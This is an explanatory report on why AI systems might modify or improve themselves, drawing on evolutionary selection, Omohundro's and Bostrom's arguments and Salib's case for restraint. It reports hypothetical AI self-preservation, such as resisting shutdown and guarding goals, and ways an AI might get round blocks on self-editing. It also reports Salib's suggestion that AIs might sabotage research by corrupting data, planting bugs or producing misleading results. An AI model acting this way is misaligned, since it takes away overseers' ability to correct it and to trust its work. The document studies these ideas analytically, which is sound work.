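# How selection and limited resources shape self-modification in AI systems

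## What do self-modification, selection and resource limits mean for an AI system?

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, tools or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or to the design of its successor. A change may not last because it fails a test, a reviewer rejects it, or a later version replaces the one that carried it. The study of which changes last draws on computer science for how a system can tell good changes from bad ones, and on evolutionary biology for how a trait can spread without anyone intending it to. Compute, the processing capacity a system uses to run, learn or test changes, limits both how well the system can judge changes and how far they can spread.

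### Program, weights and successor

A modern AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold comprises the model's instructions, memory and tools, and the control logic that determines what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by which of these parts they change.

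An agent that changes its scaffold might rewrite its own instructions, store a solution or write itself a new tool. Such edits usually take effect quickly, and a person can undo them fairly easily. Changing the weights requires more training, often on examples the model produced or on feedback from its own attempts. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower but more stable, since the gain carries over to many tasks. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but cannot remove one unwanted habit as easily as deleting a tool.

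Designing a successor differs from both because the designing system stays unchanged. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design more capable machines. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. *When AI builds itself*, published by the developer Anthropic in June 2026, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. In either sense, the thing to follow over time is a lineage, meaning a system and all its descendants.

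### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a short recipe for natural selection, and nothing in it requires genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions, which in plain words are:

- individuals in a population differ from one another (variation);
- offspring resemble their parents (inheritance);
- different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).

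Lewontin's wording of the inheritance condition was stricter, requiring parents and offspring to be alike in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that evolution by natural selection doesn't require this similarity. If tall individuals leave more offspring and their offspring inherit their height, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success after that.

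Software can meet all three conditions. Suppose a company has 900 chip-hours a day (a chip-hour is one processor running for one hour) and three versions of a coding agent, A, B and C, which differ only in the tool they use to search through code. Each starts with 300 hours. For every chip-hour, A completes 10 tasks, B 11 and C 12. Each night a scheduling program divides the next day's hours in proportion to the tasks that each version completed. A version's new share is then

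new share = old share × (its tasks per hour ÷ the average tasks per hour),

where the average runs over all the hours in the pool. The daily hours develop like this:

| | Start | After 1 night | After 10 nights | After 20 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 tasks per hour) | 300 | 273 | 92 | 20 |
| B (11 tasks per hour) | 300 | 300 | 239 | 131 |
| C (12 tasks per hour) | 300 | 327 | 569 | 749 |

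The versions vary in their search tools. Tomorrow's copies of C inherit the tool that today's copies use, and the scheduling rule makes versions with higher output spread more. This happens even if nobody at the company knows that the search tool is the cause and no version wants more hours. If the scheduler also shuffled the tools among the versions every night, C's lead would not build up, because its copies would not inherit its tool.

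Because a person wrote the scheduling rule, this process might be called breeding rather than natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers that distinction theoretically unimportant within biology. He also doesn't require variation to be random, which matters a good deal for self-modification, where an agent may write a better search tool on purpose. Selection can still act on such a variant, but it explains less of the result because most of the improvement came from the design work.

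What counts as inheritance is more debatable. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) renames the condition "retention" and counts copying, customising, imitation and the design of similar agents as ways to meet it. On this reading, even a model trained from scratch retains something, because its developer reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Designing a successor can therefore also meet the condition, and the paper's contested claim that selection would favour selfish AI systems depends on this reading.

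Here, "selection" means that some variants leave more copies or descendants than others. This excludes gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "selection pressures" for both. It compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism. It compares the forces that decide an organism's survival and reproduction to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban.

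### Fitness and drift

Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants. For AI systems, it is often convenient to measure this by the share of compute the descendants receive. Fitness is relative, as B's row in the table shows. B completes 11 tasks an hour throughout. On the first day that equals the average, so B keeps its 300 hours. C's growing share then raises the average above 11, and B's share shrinks even though B performs as well as before.

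Fitness doesn't mean quality either. If the scheduler had counted lines of code instead of completed tasks, a version that wrote bloated code would have gained hours. Faster reproduction alone can also give an advantage. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the first type multiplies by 2 each day and the second by only about 1.41 (the square root of 2). An agent version that its developers can test and redeploy in half the time would have the same kind of advantage, even if it did each task no better.

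Lewontin argued that selection doesn't need scarcity, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different speeds. The same is true of the chip-hours. If the company doubled its pool every night, the percentages would come out exactly as before, because the doubling would multiply all three versions' hours alike. A would still lose share, but its hours would grow. With a fixed pool, A's hours have to shrink for C's to grow.

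Drift is change that selection does not direct. If all three versions complete 11 tasks an hour and the scheduler draws tomorrow's copies at random from today's, one version will eventually make up the entire pool by luck. Drift can also occur in a single line of successors, as small errors accumulate from copy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment that comes close to this. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss was probably not pure chance, since asking for a humorous version encourages the model to drop details. Still, the rewrites did not compete with one another, and nothing in the procedure checked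 the facts before the next round began.

### External and internal competition

Whether A, B and C compete internally or externally depends on who controls the pool. If one company or AI system runs all three and can reassign the hours at will, the competition is internal, meaning that it takes place among the copies, parts or candidate versions of a single system. If C belongs to another firm that bids for the same chips, C is an external competitor to the system that runs A and B, meaning an agent outside that system's control that seeks the same resources. Removing every external competitor does not remove internal competition.

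Selection can occur inside a single body. Lewontin counted tumours as an example, since cancerous cells multiply faster than normal ones and crowd them out. In the mould *Neurospora*, abnormal mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy) can take over a cell, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. He also described a mutant particle in another mould, *Aspergillus*, that spreads within the organism, even though an organism that carries only the mutant form dies. A variant that outcompetes its neighbours inside a system can therefore be bad for the system.

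Programmers already use internal competition on purpose. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes Malthusian reinforcement learning, in which groups of software agents grow or shrink according to the returns they earn. The resulting crowding pushes agents away from solutions that are merely good enough.

### Three reasons why a change lasts

Suppose that C's search tool is still in use a year later. The agent may have kept the tool because it wrote it, tested it and judged it useful. The strictest version of this idea is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a number that measures how well it can expect to meet its goals. A looser procedure from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm,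 lets a system change itself first and then undoes the changes that fail to raise its rate of reward. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would have reasons to improve themselves.

The tool may equally have lasted because versions with it outcompeted those without it, as in the table, regardless of what the agent thought of it. The two reasons can conflict. An agent might conclude that checking its answers twice improves its work, modify itself to do so, and then lose chip-hours to a version that checks nothing and finishes sooner.

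The tool may also have lasted because the available resources could support it. If it had needed four times the memory that the company's chips have, it would not have lasted, regardless of what the agent thought of it or how well it did in trials on larger machines. Resource limits filter the changes produced by the other two routes, and they can favour a modest change that needs few resources over a better one that needs more.

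In practice the three reasons overlap. We can separate them by asking whether a bad result in the agent's own test, a fitter rival, or a smaller budget would have removed the change, though in many real cases more than one of these would have. Deletion alone is also weaker evidence of selection than it looks. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies off faster and no members reproduce, and he is inclined to treat such culling as only part of natural selection. A developer who tests ten candidate versions and deletes nine has only culled, because the full process also requires new versions that descend from the survivor.

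A single system can accumulate useful changes without a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the example of a single combination lock, with no offspring, that has 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. At one random guess per second, finding the phrase takes about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even when the wheels must come right one after another (23 wheels times 26 letters is 598 guesses). Arthur calls this cumulative selection, using "selection" more broadly than this report does. He says it requires random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough memory for each step to build on the last. The lock depends on a mechanism that detects a correct letter and holds it in place. For an AI system without rivals, much depends on what mechanism identifies and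 keeps changes, and on whether it keeps the right ones.

### How much AI systems contribute in 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because AI systems do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company could attribute to Claude, and Anthropic concedes that lines measure quantity, not quality. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

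In September Anthropic added a measure of research work. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below it, where the AI does large pieces under close human direction. None of the measured work was at the top level, which has no human in the loop. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

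All of this is self-reported, and some of it is Claude's assessment of Claude. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that the company calls the index a prototype. Outsiders have disputed an earlier claim about speed. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the company's best model as with no AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a related measure, the speed-up of the staff's labour, and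 guessed with low confidence that it was about 1.55 times.

These figures don't show which of Claude's changes lasted, but they give some idea of who decides which changes are kept. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge, so an AI system does part of the selecting. People still set the goals and choose which problems matter, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind them in that kind of judgement. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, humans picked an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude agents then designed every experiment.

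## Why would an AI improve itself if nothing were selecting for it?

Claude works on its successors because Anthropic's staff assign it that work. In September 2007, Omohundro argued in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that a sufficiently capable system would improve itself without being told to. Its goal, whatever it was, would give it a reason to do so even if no rival version threatened to replace it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

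### The argument from waste

Anything a system does, from running a program to building a bridge, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Having more of these resources makes almost any goal easier to reach. Omohundro calls anything that wastes them, by the system's own standards, a "vulnerability".

His simplest example is a circular preference. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving around the bay, using time and fuel on each lap only to end up where they started. Inconsistent beliefs waste resources too. Suppose an agent thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning a race and also a 60% chance of not winning it. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the horse wins, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price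 collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the horse wins.

Since John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, economists had derived the rules of rational choice from axioms. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated origin would obey a particular set of axioms, so he based his argument on the losses that irrational choices can cause. According to his theorem, a system that isn't vulnerable to such losses must act as if it maximised expected utility, with each possible outcome weighted by how likely the system thinks it is. A system that departs from this pattern therefore has a reason to correct itself if it can change its own design. Omohundro expects systems of every kind, including neural networks and theorem provers, to converge on this way of making decisions.

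Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a system has reason to find and install a more efficient algorithm as early as possible, because it does that work only once but benefits for as long as it runs. Besides efficiency, the 2007 talk derives drives towards self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity, meaning the search for new ways to reach the goal. Even a chess robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

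Self-modification is also risky for the system itself, as Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If an edit subtly changes its goals, the system may behave badly by the standards of its present goals for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects such a system to study itself in detail before changing anything, write out its goals explicitly, and guard them. He doesn't expect people to stop it from improving. Engineers might block access to its machine code or give it an aversion to editing itself, but a capable system could build a separate agent to do the modified computation, or add a new layer of software and edit only that.

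### What foresight adds to evolution

Omohundro describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved around car bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring, and the habit would have died out. Natural selection corrects only failures that occur. Economic competition has the same limit, because competitors can exploit only the weaknesses they have found.

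A system that can examine its own design can work out how it would behave in situations it has never met, and remove a vulnerability before it causes harm. This is the main difference between the self-improvement Omohundro describes and the contest between the coding agents A, B and C, in which the scheduler could penalise a flaw only after it had reduced the number of completed tasks.

However, a system that uses foresight to improve itself relies on the judgement it already has, and that judgement may contain the flaw. A bird that could redesign its body but still mistook its reflection in a bumper for a rival might give itself a harder beak. Selection would correct this mistake once bumpers became common, because it doesn't depend on a correct theory of what went wrong. Omohundro also qualifies his claim in the 2008 talk, saying that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities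 if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

### Dividing a limited budget

The efficiency drive leads to what Omohundro calls the Resource Balance Principle, a rule for dividing a limited resource among a system's parts. His example is a body with fixed room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly smaller lungs would harm it, the heart should grow. The division is best when the last unit of resource adds the same benefit in every part.

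Take an agent with 100 units of compute to divide between search (S) and memory (M), and suppose that the value of its work is

value = 3√S + 4√M.

One more unit of search adds about 3 ÷ (2√S), and one more unit of memory adds about 4 ÷ (2√M). These are equal when √M is 4/3 of √S, so M is 16/9 of S. With 100 units in total, S is 36 and M is 64.

| Budget and split | Search | Memory | Value | One more unit of search adds | One more unit of memory adds |
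|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, even split | 50 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 100 units, best split | 36 | 64 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 units, best split | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a quarter of the budget, the agent should keep the same proportions, and it still achieves half the value. An extra unit then adds twice as much value, so wasting one does more harm when the budget is small. The proportions stay the same only because both parts have returns of the same shape. If search were useless below 20 units, a budget of 25 might be better spent entirely on memory.

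The even split is only 1% worse than the best one. If the agent used 2 of its 100 units to work out the best split, the remaining 98, divided in the best proportions, would produce exactly the same value as 100 split evenly. The agent should therefore do the calculation only if it can use the answer more than once. A real agent faces a harder problem, because nobody gives it the formula and it has to use compute on trials to estimate what each part contributes.

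Omohundro applies the principle at every level of a system, including its memory. The system can forget an experience that will never recur, because it is useless for future decisions. It should store in full a lesson that could save its life, such as one about tigers, and it can compress or merge memories of intermediate value.

### When more intelligence isn't worth the cost

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful form to the idea presented four years earlier in *The basic AI drives*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving technology, acquiring resources, and cognitive enhancement, by which he means gains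 in rationality and intelligence. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that the system feels an urge. People in modern societies generally have good reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about how much irrationality is worth removing. An agent that never bets, or never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Circular preferences can be wasteful even when nobody exploits them, as when an agent burns fuel driving in circles between places because it always prefers the next one. An agent without rivals therefore has less reason to fix some of its flaws, but not all of them.

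Whether an agent has reason to improve itself also depends on its circumstances and the resources required. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise need little intelligence of its own. A present-day agent that can send hard questions to a stronger model for a small fee is in roughly that position. Similarly, in standard decision theory, information that will never change any of an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it. Some agents might even have goals that require them to stay ignorant of certain facts.

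Bostrom argues that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals were more or less unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. This claim is much narrower than the common argument. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever one wants. Bostrom's qualifications support a weaker prediction, that an agent will improve itself when it expects to gain more than it loses.

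### Salib's case for restraint

An AI that improves itself might lose its goal in the process. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), first circulated as a working paper in May 2023. He accepts the usual reasons for people to worry about building AI more capable than themselves. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, that goal gives it reasons to take resources and protect itself, and nobody has a reliable method of alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its maker intends. These reasons don't depend on the maker being human, so they also apply to an AI considering a more capable successor. When Salib writes that AIs "fear" or "want" something, he means only that they would act as if they did.

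Salib gives two reasons why an AI may not be able to pass its own goal to a successor by copying the code that defines its objective. First, if the objective rewards each system only for the paper clips that it makes itself, a faithful copy would compete with the original for steel. Second, and more importantly, the AI may not be pursuing its official objective. In an experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before it opened the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys.

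The same thing could happen between an AI and its successor. Training that rewards paper clips might produce one AI that values bending metal and a better one that values casting it. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them. Human researchers have not solved much the same problem. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) had already used economic models to study the incentives against self-improvement. Those models assume that an AI can improve only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment. Salib considers both assumptions debatable and avoids them.

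Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align the improved version with its current goals. He considers all six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves, then pauses once it recognises the risk | Moderate |
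| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

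Salib thinks the most likely order by far is that AIs first become able to recognise the risk of improving themselves, then to carry out the improvement, and then to align the result. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be skilled at machine learning research. Alignment should come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

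Restraint fails completely in the three orders marked as highly dangerous. Salib replies that these orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than he believes, in which case people could probably solve it too. But that doesn't necessarily follow. An AI might find a way to preserve a simple goal of its own without making it easier for people to specify theirs, which Salib agrees are complex and hard to define.

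Salib's argument can also fail when every AI involved would prefer not to improve itself. Several AIs might get into an arms race in which each improves itself because it expects the others to. Salib thinks AIs may escape this more easily than governments or companies do, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. But people could go on building more capable systems until there were too many AIs to coordinate, or until one of the systems people built was itself dangerous.

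### How much risk an agent would accept

Salib's argument gives an AI a reason for caution, but how much caution depends on the odds and the payoffs. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 50 units of its goal as it is. A successor would achieve 100 units if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping the goal is above 50%. If the successor could achieve 1,000 units, any chance above 5% would be enough. The threshold rises if a successor with other goals would destroy what the agent had already achieved. It falls if the developer is about to replace the agent anyway, because then the agent gives up little by taking the risk. This is one reason Bostrom's special case matters so much, because an agent with unbounded goals might accept a large risk of failure for a large enough gain.

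An agent can also choose safer improvements. When Salib posted a shorter version of his argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, commenters suggested faster processors, narrow AI tools, and temporary copies deleted after a task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform what a system can do. His argument therefore applies most strongly to retraining and creating successors, and gives a coding agent little reason to refuse a better search tool.

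Another commenter proposed making small changes with regular backups, so that the AI could reverse any that went wrong. Salib answered that a version with altered goals would want to keep them, so it would not restore the old ones. This objection is good if the altered version controls the backups, but weaker if the original keeps running separately and decides which version survives. The original would still have to notice that the goals had changed.

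### Do current models fit the argument?

Omohundro and Salib both reason about agents that pursue a goal over time, foresee the results of their actions and can act on themselves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critique from Utrecht University, argues that an ordinary program's goal doesn't extend beyond the actions it was programmed to consider. A chess program's goal, for example, has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers gave it to search. More computing power lets it search that space more deeply, but doesn't add breaking into other computers to the list of moves. This is a good objection to Omohundro's chess robot if the robot is only a chess program, but it applies less to a coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, sometimes including those of its own scaffold.

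Current models therefore have more of the means that Omohundro's argument requires than AI systems did when he wrote, but it is less clear that they have the goals. A coding agent usually gets its goal from a person's instructions, and the goal ends with the task. If the task takes an hour, writing a better search tool may save the agent more time than it takes, but retraining its own weights is unlikely to. By Omohundro's reasoning, such an agent would make small, quick improvements. Training could also leave a model with more lasting goals, as it did with the AI that collected keys, but a model's success at assigned tasks doesn't show whether it has such goals.

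Salib's evidence about models ends with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It could explain the arguments about AI risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but didn't seem very good at machine learning research. Models have since become much better at research, so the two abilities have so far appeared in the order he forecast. Anthropic's figures don't show the pause he predicts, since the share of research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026. He could still be right, because Claude may not yet have the general human-level ability he has in mind. A model may also have no lasting goals to protect, even if it can explain why a successor could threaten such goals.

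People also still decide to build the next model, whereas Salib's argument is about AIs that make this decision themselves. He excludes systems that people use to improve AI but that have no awareness of their own goals, and he calls their development a serious danger. Claude is much more general than these systems, but its reasons for restraint would likewise make no difference unless it acted on them against the people directing the work. Salib considers this possibility, suggesting that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs in their code or produce misleading results to slow human progress.

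## What does the mathematics say when AI systems design their successors?

Salib's argument is about whether an AI would choose to design a successor. AI systems already help design their successors when people ask them to, and people then give more compute to the versions that perform well. A population of AI systems developed this way would not obviously improve over the generations. Evolutionary biologists have worked out when a population improves if its organisms copy themselves with random errors. In April 2026, Kenneth Harris published a mathematical model in which programs design their descendants instead.

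### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, for a population that copies itself perfectly, mean fitness rises in each generation by

rise in mean fitness = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three programs hold shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a company's compute and have fitness 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The mean is 1.16 and the variance is 0.0364, so the mean should rise by about 0.031, to 1.19. Working out the new shares directly gives the same result. They are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, and their mean fitness is 1.19. Since a variance is never negative, the mean can't fall, and it stops rising only when all the remaining programs are equally fit.

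The theorem is a special case of an equation by the geneticist George Price, which holds for any measurable trait:

change in the trait's mean = (covariance of fitness and trait ÷ mean fitness) + average difference between offspring and parent.

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with fitness, and the last average weights each parent by its number of offspring. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance in fitness. If copying is also perfect, the last term is zero, which leaves Fisher's result.

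With imperfect copying, the last term can outweigh the first. If the offspring of the three programs are on average 0.05 less fit than their parents, mean fitness changes by 0.031 − 0.05 and falls from 1.16 to about 1.14. The fitter programs still gain share, but copying errors lower the mean by more than selection raises it.

### Mutation load and the survival of the flattest

In biology, mutation load is the fitness that a population loses to harmful mutations. It depends on how often mutations occur and how much harm they do, and some genotypes suffer more from them than others. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) shows the consequences with two genotypes. The fitter one, A₁, leaves 3 offspring, and the other, A₂, leaves 2. Mutant offspring of A₁ become A₂, and mutant offspring of A₂ die. Each genotype's prospects depend on its replacement rate, which is its fitness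 multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are exact copies.

In one case, A₁ mutates twice as often as A₂. The table gives the replacement rates and A₁'s eventual share of the population.

| Mutants among A₁'s offspring | Mutants among A₂'s offspring | Replacement rate of A₁ | Replacement rate of A₂ | Eventual share of A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 60% |
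| 40% | 20% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0% |

The fourth row is the error threshold. From there on, A₁ can't maintain itself, even though it still leaves more offspring than A₂. The population survives until no type's replacement rate reaches 1, which happens here once more than half of A₂'s offspring are mutants. Bull and colleagues therefore distinguish between losing the best genotype and extinction, two events that virologists had often confused.

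A less fit type that tolerates errors can thus replace a fitter one that doesn't. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as height on a landscape where neighbouring points differ by one mutation. On a narrow peak, most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while on a plateau they change it little. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that this is not an alternative to survival of the fittest, since robustness is part of fitness at high mutation rates.

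The effect appears in experiments with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how Wilke and colleagues took pairs of organisms with a common ancestor and adapted one of each pair to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The organisms adapted to the low rate were fitter. But when the researchers made the two compete at increasingly high mutation rates, the less fit but more robust organisms began to win.

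Harris calculates how large the effect can be when fitness falls away from its optimum in a bell-shaped curve. Write s² for the width of the peak, σ² for the typical size of a mutation, and d for the number of traits that mutate. The population's long-run growth rate is then

height of the peak × (s² ÷ (s² + c))^(d/2), where c = (σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²s²)) ÷ 2.

Robustness matters far more for a complicated design than for a simple one. With σ² = 1 and one trait, a narrow peak (s² = 2) keeps 71% of its height and a broad one (s² = 20) keeps 89%, so the narrow peak wins if it is more than about 26% higher. With ten traits, they keep 3% and 33%, so the narrow peak has to be more than ten times as high to win.

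The chemist Manfred Eigen had found a related limit in 1971, when he studied long genomes. If each of L sites in a genome is copied wrongly with probability ν, then a fraction (1 − ν)^L of the copies contain no error. A best genotype with w times the fitness of all the others can maintain itself only if w × (1 − ν)^L is greater than 1, which means roughly

L < ln(w) ÷ ν.

With one error per hundred sites and a tenfold advantage, the genome can have at most about 230 sites. Making errors ten times rarer raises the limit to about 2,300, while doubling the advantage raises it only to about 300. This limit created a puzzle about the origin of life. *Hypercycle* explains that accurate copying requires specialised machinery such as proteins, but a genome long enough to encode them can't persist without accurate copying.

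### A tree of possible programs

Biological mutations are random, and a later mutation can approximately reverse an earlier one. Neither is likely to be true of programs that AI systems design on purpose. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in a directed tree, with a first program at the root and branches that only lead away from it. Each program has its own set of probabilities for the successors it might design. People control the fitness function, which decides how much compute a program's descendants receive. In each generation,

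compute for a new program = its parent's compute × its parent's fitness × the probability that the parent designs it.

For example, a program with 100 chip-hours and fitness 1.2 has 120 chip-hours to pass on. If it designs successor X with probability 0.75 and successor Y with probability 0.25, X receives 90 chip-hours and Y receives 30. Each program's share of the population is its compute divided by the total compute. A program that proposes itself as its successor appears again later in the tree with the same code.

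The Price equation still applies, but its last term now measures how much better or worse the designs are than their designers. Good designers could make this term positive, and mean fitness would then rise faster than selection alone could raise it. But the model doesn't require the term to be positive, so Fisher's guarantee holds only under further conditions. In some of Harris's trees, every program designs successors less fit than itself, and mean fitness keeps falling however strictly people allocate compute.

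### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how much compute its descendants will eventually have. A version that does excellent work might design bad successors, and a mediocre version might design good ones. Harris's measure of long-term success is the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which the total compute of a program's descendants multiplies per generation. If Z(s) is the compute that one unit invested in the program has become after s generations, before dividing by the total, then the exponent is the value that

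Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as s grows. It equals the geometric mean of the lineage's mean fitness over time.

A lineage's fitness might alternate between 2.0 and 0.4 because every second redesign breaks something that the next one repairs. Its arithmetic mean fitness is 1.2, but its compute is multiplied by 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two generations, which is a factor of about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) per generation. A rival lineage with a steady fitness of 1.0 will therefore replace it.

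| Generations | Compute of the alternating lineage | Compute of the steady lineage | Share of the alternating lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.02 | 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1 | 10% |

Anyone who checked only after the first, third, fifth and seventh generations would have thought the alternating lineage was ahead. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, is built around a similar concern, since it evaluates each version by how well its descendants perform.

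Harris proves that a child's lineage exponent can't be higher than its parent's. The child's descendants are also the parent's descendants, so the parent's lineage must grow at least as fast as the child's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, only programs that have the same exponent as the root can have descendants with a lasting share of compute.

In one of his examples, the root has fitness 1, and each program designs two possible successors with equal probability, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.125, and so on. A lineage that always takes the better branch approaches a fitness of 2. One that takes the worse branch at the first step falls to 0.5 and can never exceed 1, even if it takes the better branch at every later step. A program that goes up at the first step and down at the second has a fitness of 1.25,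 which is above average, but its lineage can never exceed 1.5, and its descendants' share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. In biology a later mutation might undo the mistake, but a lineage in a tree cannot return to a branch it didn't take.

Some lineages have no exponent. Harris constructs one whose fitness switches between 1 and 2 for periods that lengthen so quickly that each outweighs everything before it, so the average never settles. He handles such cases with an upper and a lower exponent. One group of programs is certain to displace the rest if its lower exponent is greater than their upper exponent. If only its upper exponent is greater, the group repeatedly comes close to taking over, but its rivals may keep recovering.

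### Two ways to keep what works

Harris's first extra condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η (eta) of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Each program can meet this condition simply by nominating itself as one possible successor. Under η-preservation, the geometric mean of the population's fitness cannot stay below η × f* in the long run, where f* is the highest fitness that programs can reach or approach.

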